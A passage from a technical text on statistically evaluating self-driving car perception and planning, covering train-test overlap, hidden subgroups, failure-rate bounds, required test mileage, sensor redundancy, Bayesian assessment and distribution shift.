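Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found the same overlap in NAVSIM, a benchmark for models that plan a car's path. They trained each planner once on the original split and once on a split by place, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen. The planners with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they had never trained in the area, and one without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where the original training data included a drive past the same spot and 0.7 points elsewhere.

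Two studies disagree about whether a planner scores lower in a city left out of its training data. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) removed all the Pittsburgh drives from a planner's training data and found no drop in its score there, but the test scenes were partly computer-generated. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other planners on the original recordings, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. A planner without sensors lost 3.3 points, so unfamiliar places probably explain most of the drop but not all of it. It is not yet known whether the generated scenes prevent the drop.

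In at least one case, overlap between training and test areas seems to have been harmless. *BhopalMLS* (2026) presents a dataset for labelling the points in a laser scan as road, vehicle and so on. Models scored 0.33 points higher on test scenes away from the training areas than on scenes that overlapped them. This is weaker evidence than retraining would give, because the two groups of scenes came from different mixes of routes. Still, a model can probably recognise a vehicle from its shape without knowing the street.

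The right split depends on where the system will be used. A shuttle that drives one loop for years can fairly be tested on streets from its training data, because it will keep driving those same streets. A manufacturer that sells cars throughout a country needs test streets that are not in the training data. In both cases, the team needs to know where and when each image was taken.

In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), ten engineers at a car maker described how they deal with leakage. They knew about the problem but mostly noticed it when a score looked suspiciously good, and they relied more on experience than on special tools to prevent it.

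### Averages that hide a failing group

Even with perfect labels and a clean split, an average score can hide poor performance on one slice of the data, as SMIRK's did, and it can rise while performance on that slice gets worse. Suppose a test set contains 990 pedestrians on foot and ten in wheelchairs. A detector finds 985 of the people on foot and four of the wheelchair users, so its recall is 98.9%. A new version finds 988 people on foot and two wheelchair users, which raises recall to 99.0% although it now misses eight of the ten wheelchair users instead of six.

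A tester can catch this by scoring wheelchair users as a separate slice, but only if somebody has labelled them. Researchers call it "hidden stratification" when a class contains an important group that nobody labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*). Doctors treat the condition with a drain, a tube visible on the X-ray, and most of the positive images in the dataset showed one.

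The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without one, who were untreated and had the most to gain from a diagnosis.

Testers can look for such groups by listing them in advance with an expert, by checking the failures for a common feature, or by having an algorithm group similar images and then scoring the model on each group. A list made in advance includes only the groups the expert thinks of. The other two methods can reveal unexpected groups, but only if the test set contains enough examples of a group to show a pattern.

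An average can also hide serious failures, as NAVSIM's scores show. Each scene receives a score for progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance, which is then multiplied by penalties for causing a collision and for leaving the drivable area, so a serious failure can reduce the score to zero. Without training in the test area, DiffusionDrive's average fell from 87.5 to 81.4, mainly because the share of scenes scoring zero almost doubled, from 5.4% to 10.6%. The average of the other scenes fell only from 92.5 to 91.1. From the overall average alone, a reader could not tell this from slightly worse driving in general, so assessing safety also requires the share of scenes scoring zero.

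A severe penalty also helps only if the system has a chance to fail during the test. Löwens and colleagues built a planner that used stored information from earlier drives at the same place instead of camera images of the current scene. It couldn't see other cars, yet it scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for the same design with cameras. It avoided penalties partly by driving cautiously, and each test covers only four seconds.

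### Weighting by distance and severity

A scoring rule can give more weight to the errors that matter most. If mᵢ is 1 when the detector misses pedestrian i and 0 otherwise, a weighted miss rate is

Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight for that pedestrian. One simple choice is a weight of 1 for people within the car's stopping distance and 0 for everyone else. With speed v, a reaction time t and braking at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is vt + v²/2a. For half a second's reaction and braking at 6 metres per second squared, this comes to 23 metres at 50 km/h and 78 metres at 100 km/h. Failing to detect someone 60 metres away in a single frame is therefore no emergency at the lower speed, but at the higher one it is already too late to stop.

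Users have to set these weights for their own vehicles, as with the harm values the National Academies proposed. They should still publish the unweighted counts for each distance, because a company that chose its weights after seeing the results could make almost any detector look good.

Where a dataset doesn't record distance, an object's size in the image is a rough substitute. Penquitt and colleagues tested Grounding DINO on COCO, using a version of average precision that accounts for disagreement between labellers. The model scored 55.1% overall, 78.8% on large objects and 38.4% on small ones. In road images, small objects are often distant pedestrians or children.

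### Using the same test set for years

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new ImageNet test set, to find out whether years of reuse had caused models to overfit the original. They took new photographs from Flickr and asked workers whether each one showed the intended class. The share who said yes is the image's selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy it is to recognise. They also measured it for the original validation images, then chose 10,000 new images, ten per class, with selection frequencies similar to those of the originals.

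Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on this version. It fell by only about 3 points on an easier version that required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and rose by about 2 points on another that used the images with the highest frequencies. Small changes in how people choose test images can therefore change accuracy as much as years of progress in models.

Recht and colleagues doubted that overuse of the old test set explained the drop, because each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Overuse should have made the newest models gain less on the new images than on the old ones. The researchers suggested that the new images were slightly harder in some way that selection frequency didn't capture.

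Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) proposed a statistical explanation in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Only a few workers rate each image, so its measured selection frequency depends partly on chance. For example, suppose workers recognise clear images 90% of the time and unclear ones 60% of the time, and eight of ten workers approve a particular image. If the image comes from a collection in which 80% of images are clear, it has about an 86% chance of being clear. If it comes from unfiltered search results in which only 30% are clear, the chance is 41%. ImageNet's builders had already filtered their images, so new images with the same number of votes were probably harder on average.

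After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop. Neither team found much sign that years of reuse had spoiled ImageNet. The accuracies come from models of the 2010s and are out of date, but the dispute shows how hard it is to reproduce a test set's difficulty later.

Organisers can limit the damage from reusing a test set by keeping its labels secret, as the ImageNet and COCO organisers did, and by restricting the number of submissions. Hardt and Recht's worst-case formula implies that allowing 50 submissions instead of 10,000 would cut the possible distortion of scores on ImageNet's validation images from about 45 percentage points to about 3. A hidden test set still gradually becomes less reliable, because every published score reveals something about it.

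A fresh test set avoids this. To avoid the ImageNetV2 dispute as well, the organisers can collect extra images at the start, divide them at random by place and recording, and seal several test sets for later years. If a model then does worse on a newly opened set by more than chance would explain, a change in how people chose the images can't be the reason. However, sealed sets become outdated as new kinds of road user, such as electric scooters, appear.

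## What a test score proves about rare failures

A detector that gets every test image right may still fail in use, even if the labels are correct, the split is clean and the test images are independent draws from the conditions the system will meet. A detector that rarely fails will often get through a test without an error by luck. A perfect score therefore only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of images.

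### The limit after a perfect score

A detector that fails on a share p of all inputs gets one random image right with probability 1 − p, and n independent images right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out a failure rate of p or more, at confidence 1 − a, if a detector that bad would have had at most a probability a of a perfect score:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/p images. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6/p images.

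If the detector fails k times, the limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of exactly a:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = a

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. This is the exact binomial limit, and with k = 0 it reduces to the first formula. The table gives the approximate number of images a tester needs at 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Ten failures |
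|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 17,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 170,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 17 million |

For a test set of 5,000 images, the size of COCO's validation set, the limit is about 6 in 10,000 with no failures and 9.5 in 10,000 with one. A test of this size therefore can't show that any detector's failure rate is as low as 1 in 10,000. Looser requirements need far less data. Pai's taxiway detector is allowed to miss a sign in one image in ten, and 29 independent images without a miss would be enough to show that it meets this requirement.

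These limits hold only for a first attempt. A team that fixes every failure and reruns the same images will eventually get a perfect score, but the formula no longer applies to that score.

The same reasoning works for measurements. In *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) start a simulated robot from n random points, score how far each run stays from breaking a safety requirement, and keep the worst score. With confidence 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, at most a share p of all runs would score lower. For example, if a car makes 3,000 random approaches and always stops at least 4 metres from a pedestrian, a tester can be 95% confident that at most one approach in 1,000 would end closer.

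### Situations missing from the test set

If a situation occurs in 1 of 10,000 images, the probability that a random test set of 5,000 contains no example of it is (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. A detector that always fails in this situation and never fails otherwise would therefore get a perfect score on most such test sets. The limit of 6 in 10,000 would still be correct, since the detector's overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but it would not bound the failure rate in this situation, which is 100%.

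If wheelchair users appear in 1 of 10,000 images, a random set needs about 30,000 images to have a 95% chance of containing even one, and one example proves very little. To show at 95% confidence that a detector finds more than 90% of wheelchair users, a test must include 29 of them, and the detector must find every one. Showing more than 99% takes 299 with no misses, and showing more than 99.9% takes 2,995. A team would have to collect about 3 million random images to get 299 wheelchair users, so teams search for rare cases, stage them or use targeted sampling. These calculations don't cover kinds of cases that nobody has thought of.

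### When 52,000 images count as 3,350

Hawkins's traffic sign dataset has about 52,000 images. If they were independent and a detector got all of them right, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.6 in 10,000. But the images probably come from the German benchmark, which has 30 pictures of each physical sign, so they are not independent.

To correct for this, let m be the number of frames per scene and r the correlation between failures in two frames of the same scene. If each frame's result has variance σ², the total for a scene has variance mσ² from the single frames plus m(m − 1)rσ² from the pairs. That is larger than the variance for m independent frames by a factor of

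1 + (m − 1)r

which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of images by it gives the effective sample size. With m = 30 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so 52,000 images count as about 3,350.

| Correlation r | Effective sample size | Limit with no failures, per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 13,300 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 3,350 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 1,730 | 17 |

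A correlation of 0.5 can easily arise, for instance if all failures come from a few difficult scenes in which the detector misses half the frames. Thirty frames of such a scene are almost certain to reveal the problem, so more frames add almost nothing. The result depends on whether the test includes such a scene. The design effect is only an approximation for perfect scores, but here it gives 3,350, close to the figure of about 3,470 from a direct calculation.

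Testers can estimate r, the correlation between results on images from the same scene, from the pattern of failures. After a perfect score there are no failures to estimate it from, so the cautious choice is to set r to 1 and count scenes instead of images. Even that count overstates the evidence if several scenes share a possible cause of failure, such as low sun on one afternoon.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine how doubts about whether test results are independent should affect an assessor's confidence. Failures can cluster because a vehicle enters difficult conditions and stays in them, or because a first failure corrupts the software's internal state. In some of their scenarios, a test with no failures justifies less confidence than a test with a few, because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't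 cluster, while a run of successes may only mean that the test never reached a cluster. They also find cases in which assuming independence does no harm.

### How many miles a car would have to drive

The rule of three also applies to a whole vehicle, with miles in place of images. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove they are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

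This case requires the least testing, since it assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a tester must observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock's main results, all at 95% confidence, are as follows.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
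| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, a car that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing. A car that is only 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion miles to show a lower death rate.

For this calculation, Kalra and Paddock assume that every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, and that the car doesn't change during the test. They use the average for all American roads as the standard because they have in mind cars that can drive anywhere. They also treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They point out that allowing for this uncertainty would require even more miles.

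In 2016 no fleet had driven close to these distances. By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). That is just under Kalra and Paddock's lowest figure of 275 million miles, which is enough only if nobody has died. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. The fleet also drives in particular cities, and its software has almost certainly changed over that time.

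Common failures are much easier to measure than rare ones. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the study's roughly 50 million miles, that is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be chance. These crash rates don't establish the death rate, because the cars could avoid most minor crashes and still have a rare flaw that causes fatal ones.

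### From missed obstacles to collisions

Testing parts of the problem separately can take far less driving. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) analyse a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road and has to brake for stationary objects. Its collision rate is

collisions per kilometre = obstacles per kilometre × share of obstacles for which it fails to brake in time

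Suppose the target is less than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. The car meets it if the road has less than one obstacle per 100 kilometres and the car fails to brake for fewer than one obstacle in 1,000. If each of these two limits has 95% confidence, the collision limit has at least 90% confidence, because the chance that at least one of the two is wrong is at most 5% plus 5%.

The camera usually gets several chances to detect an obstacle but, as with Pai's taxiway signs, the extra chances help only if its misses don't cluster. To prove the car safe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which a camera that misses an obstacle once misses it every time. To prove it unsafe, they assume, optimistically, that misses are independent and show that the car still fails to meet its safety target.

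The paper also calculates the data needed for a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres at 90% confidence. If the car meets both limits with a factor of two to spare, about 15,900 obstacle tests and 26,500 kilometres of road observations would each have an 80% chance of success. Showing the same thing by driving the whole car would take at least 2.3 million kilometres without a collision.

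However, the road in this example has one obstacle per 2,000 kilometres, so meeting 15,900 of them in ordinary driving would take about 32 million kilometres. The team therefore has to stage them, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments. The saving depends on the staged obstacles being as hard to detect as those on real roads. Their example also ignores false alarms, which they acknowledge can cause accidents when a car brakes suddenly in traffic.

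### Redundant sensors

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled images a direct proof of safety would need. The estimate starts from German traffic in 2019, which caused about one death per 250 million kilometres. Its most favourable case assumes that a car must be ten times safer than a human driver, that half of the remaining risk may come from perception, and that one frame every 10 metres counts as an independent test. The proof would then need 1.5 trillion frames with no fatal error. Labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output that year. Frames 10 metres apart are not always independent, since glare can last much longer than that.

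Redundancy could reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a camera and a lidar each look for obstacles, and the car brakes if either detects one. If their failures are independent and each misses one obstacle in 1,000, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. A tester can then check each sensor against a limit of 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 obstacles per sensor at 97.5% confidence, instead of testing the pair on 3 million. In Gottschalk and colleagues' favourable case, two independent systems would reduce the 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million, and three to 1.5 million.

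If the failures have a correlation ρ, the rate at which both systems fail is approximately

ρp + p²

where p is the failure rate of each. With p at 1 in 1,000, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the joint rate from 1 to 11 in a million. A correlation of 0.6 raises it to about 600 in a million, so the second sensor hardly helps.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured such correlations in small neural networks that classify handwritten letters or tiny photographs. Two networks trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.71 on letters and about 0.74 on photographs. Training them on separate data lowered these figures to 0.58 and about 0.65, while changing the networks' design made almost no difference. When the researchers penalised networks for making the same mistakes, an extreme penalty brought the correlation on letters below 0.3 but reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

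Different inputs worked better. When five networks saw the same three-dimensional digit, each from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25, which would reduce the data requirement by at most a factor of ten. These are toy tasks, and Gottschalk and colleagues say the results do not apply directly to a camera and a lidar. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give a reason to expect lower correlation from real sensors. Daylight affects a camera's signal but should not affect a lidar's, so once the weather and the scene are fixed, the remaining errors should be nearly independent.

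But the weather varies in operation. Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving, both sensors independently miss 10% of obstacles in fog, and neither misses any in clear air. Each sensor then misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall. Multiplying those two rates gives an estimated joint failure rate of one in a million, but the true rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

A team could try to prove that the correlation is low enough, but Gottschalk and colleagues show that this takes about as much data as testing the complete system. In the example with a target of one in a million, the proof takes about 2.7 million observations, compared with 3 million for the direct test. Redundancy may well make the car safer, but it saves test data only if the team can justify independence in some other way, for example from the physics of the sensors.

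### Counting evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. In a mailing-list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers who later reworked the calculation objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions, and that these already justify some confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to include that confidence in the calculation.

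Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results to give the probability that the car is safe enough. The 95% in the rule of three instead means that an unsafe car would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. With few or no failures in the data, the Bayesian result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible rate.

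Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε, along with a tiny rate that no car could beat, since tyres can always burst. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car. After a test without failures, this prior puts the probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the required limit p, where an unsafe car is hardest to expose. The confidence after n miles without a failure is then

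θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of that rate. The table gives their results for 10% and 90% and adds two values from the same formula.

| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
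| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is already 90% confident before road testing that a car meets its safety goal needs about 69 million test miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Starting at 50% confidence barely reduces the requirement. At 95%, the car needs no road test, because the assessor has already assumed what the test was meant to show. If the goal is only that the car be twice as safe as a human driver, the requirement at 90% confidence doubles to about 137 million miles.

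Test driving can't establish that 90%, since showing a death rate a hundred times lower than human drivers' would take more than 20 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and doesn't use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They also suggest checking how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This argument is sensible for a car with such a backup, but a benchmark score for the car's pedestrian detector adds little support to it. The backup must also intervene at the right time, which is difficult if it depends on the same detector.

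After 43 deaths, the method requires 79 billion miles of driving to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, compared with about 6.4 billion under a standard prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. Deaths are far more probable if the car has missed its goal, so they quickly reduce the initial confidence that the car met it.

Software updates also require more test miles. After 69 million miles with one version, an assessor who is 99% sure that the next version is at least as safe needs another 19 million miles. An assessor who is 80% sure needs another 170 million, more than the first version needed, because the strong initial confidence applied only to the first version. Moving to a new city has the same effect in this model.

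### A failure rate for each situation

All these calculations use a single failure rate for the whole operating domain. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that divides the domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps a separate estimate for each. They imagine a detector running in "shadow mode", processing real sensor data without controlling the car. Every success or failure updates the estimate for the current situation. If the system is only 80% sure that it is in fog, a failure there counts as 0.8 of a failure for fog and 0.2 for the alternative.

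Each estimate adds one success and one failure to the detector's actual record, so s successes in n trials give an estimate of (s + 1)/(n + 2). Herd and colleagues tested a recent detector, YOLOv12, on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset with weather labels. The detector's results for people were as follows.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
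| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure looks very precise, but it doesn't show that the detector missed most of the 22 people in fog. That sample is small, but an exact 95% confidence interval for recall in fog runs from 8% to 45%, so the weakness is probably real. The interval assumes that the 22 cases are independent, but they may have come from only a handful of photographs.

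CUBICS calculates an overall figure by weighting each situation by how often it occurs. For people, this gives 65.3%, the same as pooling all the images, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from having little data for some situations and not knowing exactly how common each situation is, neither of which pooling accounts for.

The starting assumption matters when data are scarce. The test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates a recall of 33% for that case, which Herd and colleagues consider more sensible than 0%, though highly uncertain. For a safety claim, an assessor should instead use the lower end of the plausible range, as conservative Bayesian inference does, because the starting assumption pulls the CUBICS estimate towards 50%.

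Wrong weather tags also distort estimates most where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the fog category, even small amounts noticeably raised the estimate for fog. Mistagging is a practical concern because the automatic taggers Yoo and colleagues tested rarely recognised light fog at night. CUBICS also treats every miss within a situation as equally serious, gives old data as much weight as new data, and can't account for situations nobody has defined.

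Setting a separate lower limit on recall for each combination of Hawkins's six attributes takes a lot of data, because there are 1,728 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is above 95% in one combination takes 59 independent signs with no misses, so covering all of them takes about 102,000 signs. Each limit would still have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so as many as 86 could be wrong on average.

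A team doesn't need a tight limit on the failure rate in every situation. If fog at dawn makes up 1 in 10,000 images, assuming that the detector always fails there adds only 1 in 10,000 to its estimated overall failure rate. That is acceptable for a system that may fail on 1 input in 1,000, provided there is good evidence that the situation is that rare. If a system may fail on only 1 input in a million, its developers have to test it in that fog or keep it off the road when the fog comes.

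## What a test score proves when conditions change

Suppose a manufacturer tests a pedestrian detector on 30,000 independent images from one city in summer and finds no failures. It can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but only for that city in summer. In November the same streets are darker and wetter, and the test images are no longer a random sample of what the car's camera records. The limit the manufacturer can claim for November depends on what it can show about how the two seasons differ.

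### How far the failure rate can rise

Total variation distance measures how much two mixes of inputs differ. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the standard definition, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two mixes give to any one event:

d = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

Here P is the test mix and Q the operating mix. A failure is itself an event, so its probability can't differ between the mixes by more than d:

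failure rate in operation ≤ failure rate in the test + d

If the proven limit is 1 in 10,000 and d is 0.01, the failure rate in operation could be 0.0101, or about 1 in 100. For example, d is 0.01 if snow makes up 1% of winter driving, the test had none, and everything else keeps its proportions. A detector that never works in snow would then fail on about 1 in 100 images. To be sure that the limit no more than doubles, the manufacturer would need d to be at most 0.0001, which means almost nothing has changed.

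It would also have to know d. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating d impractical without the probability densities of both mixes, which nobody has for camera images. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) derives a bound from the Hellinger distance instead. This bound works for any model and requires only a sample of results from the original test as data, but the user still has to specify how far apart the two mixes might be.

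Total variation distance also doesn't account for whether a change affects the detector. A new camera with a slight colour cast could make every image distinguishable from the old ones, so d would be 1 and the bound useless, even if the detector worked as well as before. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives a tighter bound for a related guarantee by comparing only the model's errors in the two conditions, so changes that don't affect those errors don't count. But finding the errors requires labelled images from the new conditions, and with enough of those the manufacturer could measure the new failure rate directly.

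### When familiar situations become more common

Sometimes the situations stay the same and only their frequencies change. If no situation becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate is at most k times the old one. With k = 10, an upper limit of 1 failure in 10,000 becomes 1 in 1,000. This limit does not apply to new situations. If the test had no snow and winter brings some, no finite k covers the increase from zero.

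Bishop and Povyakalo worked out this rule for emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016). Their example has 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five types of incident, which puts the probability of failure per demand below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The rarest type accounts for only six of the tests, or 0.2%.

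If that type makes up 10.2% of real incidents, it is 51 times as common as in the test, and the simple rule raises the limit to 51 in 1,000. An exact calculation gives 40 in 1,000, because six successes can't rule out a failure rate of 39% for this type of incident, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%.

Preparing for such a change takes fairly little extra testing. With 300 more tests of the rarest type, a 10% increase in total testing, the limit would have risen only to 2.2 in 1,000. With 300 more tests of every type, it would have stayed at 1 in 1,000 for any changes in frequency of up to ten percentage points.

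A tester who can't list the types of situation in advance can look for the worst group in the data. If no situation becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test data, the worst possible mix is the hardest 1/k of that data. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) estimates a model's loss on such a group and lets the tester hold part of the mix fixed, for instance by varying the weather but not the types of road. Small groups are harder to assess. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024), the error margin is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so it is ten times as wide for the worst 1% as for the worst 10%.

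### The worst mix of three scenarios

A manufacturer usually knows roughly how common the main scenarios could be. In this invented example, it has tested a detector in three scenarios and knows the lowest and highest share of cases each could make up.

| Scenario | Share of test | Possible share in operation | Limit on failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 50–80% | 1 |
| Rain by day | 20% | 10–30% | 10 |
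| Night | 10% | 10–30% | 50 |

With the test's mix of scenarios, the overall limit is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 7.7 failures per 10,000. The worst mix gives every scenario its minimum share, which uses up 70%, and assigns the remaining 30% starting with the scenario that fails most. Night gets 20 percentage points, which brings it to its maximum of 30%. Rain gets the other 10, which brings it to 20%, and clear days stay at their minimum of 50%. The overall limit is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 17.5 per 10,000, more than twice as high.

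This is the National Academies' condition when every failure does equal harm. The manufacturer could bring the worst case down to 10 per 10,000 by testing enough at night to halve the limit there to 25. This takes about 1,640 independent night images without a failure, instead of 820, if each of the three limits has 98.3% confidence so that all three hold together with at least 95%. Another 820 clear-day images would barely change the worst case.

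The calculation assumes that the failure rate within each scenario stays the same. If the new city has unlit streets, driving at night there is harder than in the test, and the limit of 50 no longer holds. Dividing night into lit and unlit streets would solve this particular problem, but the manufacturer would then have to test each separately.

### When the new conditions look easier

An assessor may have good reason to think that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case. In its example, a car drives through the winter without a failure and continues into summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving but 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor starts out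 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in either season.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios add as much confidence as about 120 summer ones, even though the car, city and roads are the same, and that further winter driving adds less and less. The assessor couldn't use summer tests in the same way to support a claim about winter, because they couldn't argue that the car is no more likely to fail in winter than in summer.

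### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adjusts a model's output to keep the error rate at or below a chosen level, α, instead of measuring the error rate of a fixed output. A classifier then returns a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", and the method guarantees that the set contains the right label with probability at least 1 − α.

The developer first runs the trained model on n labelled images held out from training, called the calibration set. Each image gets a score, often 1 minus the model's probability for the correct label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new image, the prediction set includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest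 score.

If the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds for any model, though a poor model produces large sets. Images drawn independently from the same mix are exchangeable, but a November image is not exchangeable with calibration images taken in summer.

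*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to set the alert threshold of a system that warns drivers of danger. This guarantees that the system misses at most a share ε of dangerous situations, using as few as 1/ε examples. For ε = 5%, that is about 20 examples, whereas the exact binomial limit requires 59 without a miss.

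The method needs fewer examples because its guarantee is weaker. The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. If a developer has 19 independent examples and sets the threshold so that all 19 trigger an alert, there is still a 38% chance that the system misses more than 5% of dangerous situations, and a 14% chance that it misses more than 10%. An assessor who must approve one particular system needs the stricter limit.

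Luo and colleagues point out that misses may also cluster. This matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but a company with a large fleet could have many misses at once. However, they found little correlation between misses in two driving datasets.

A conformal guarantee for an object detector often leaves out the objects that the detector misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that one method's margins around boxes come close to their target on COCO, but only for objects that the detector has found. Another method, for railway signals, enlarges the boxes until they cover missed objects too. This can't work in an image without any boxes, and two of the three detectors tested could not reach the target. A guarantee for a braking system therefore has to come from calibrating the confidence threshold, so that missed pedestrians count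 as errors.

### How an average guarantee fails rare classes

The guarantee holds only on average across inputs, so like any average score, it can hide a failing group. If wheelchair users make up 1% of pedestrians and the output never includes the right label for them, 90.9% coverage for everyone else still gives 90% overall.

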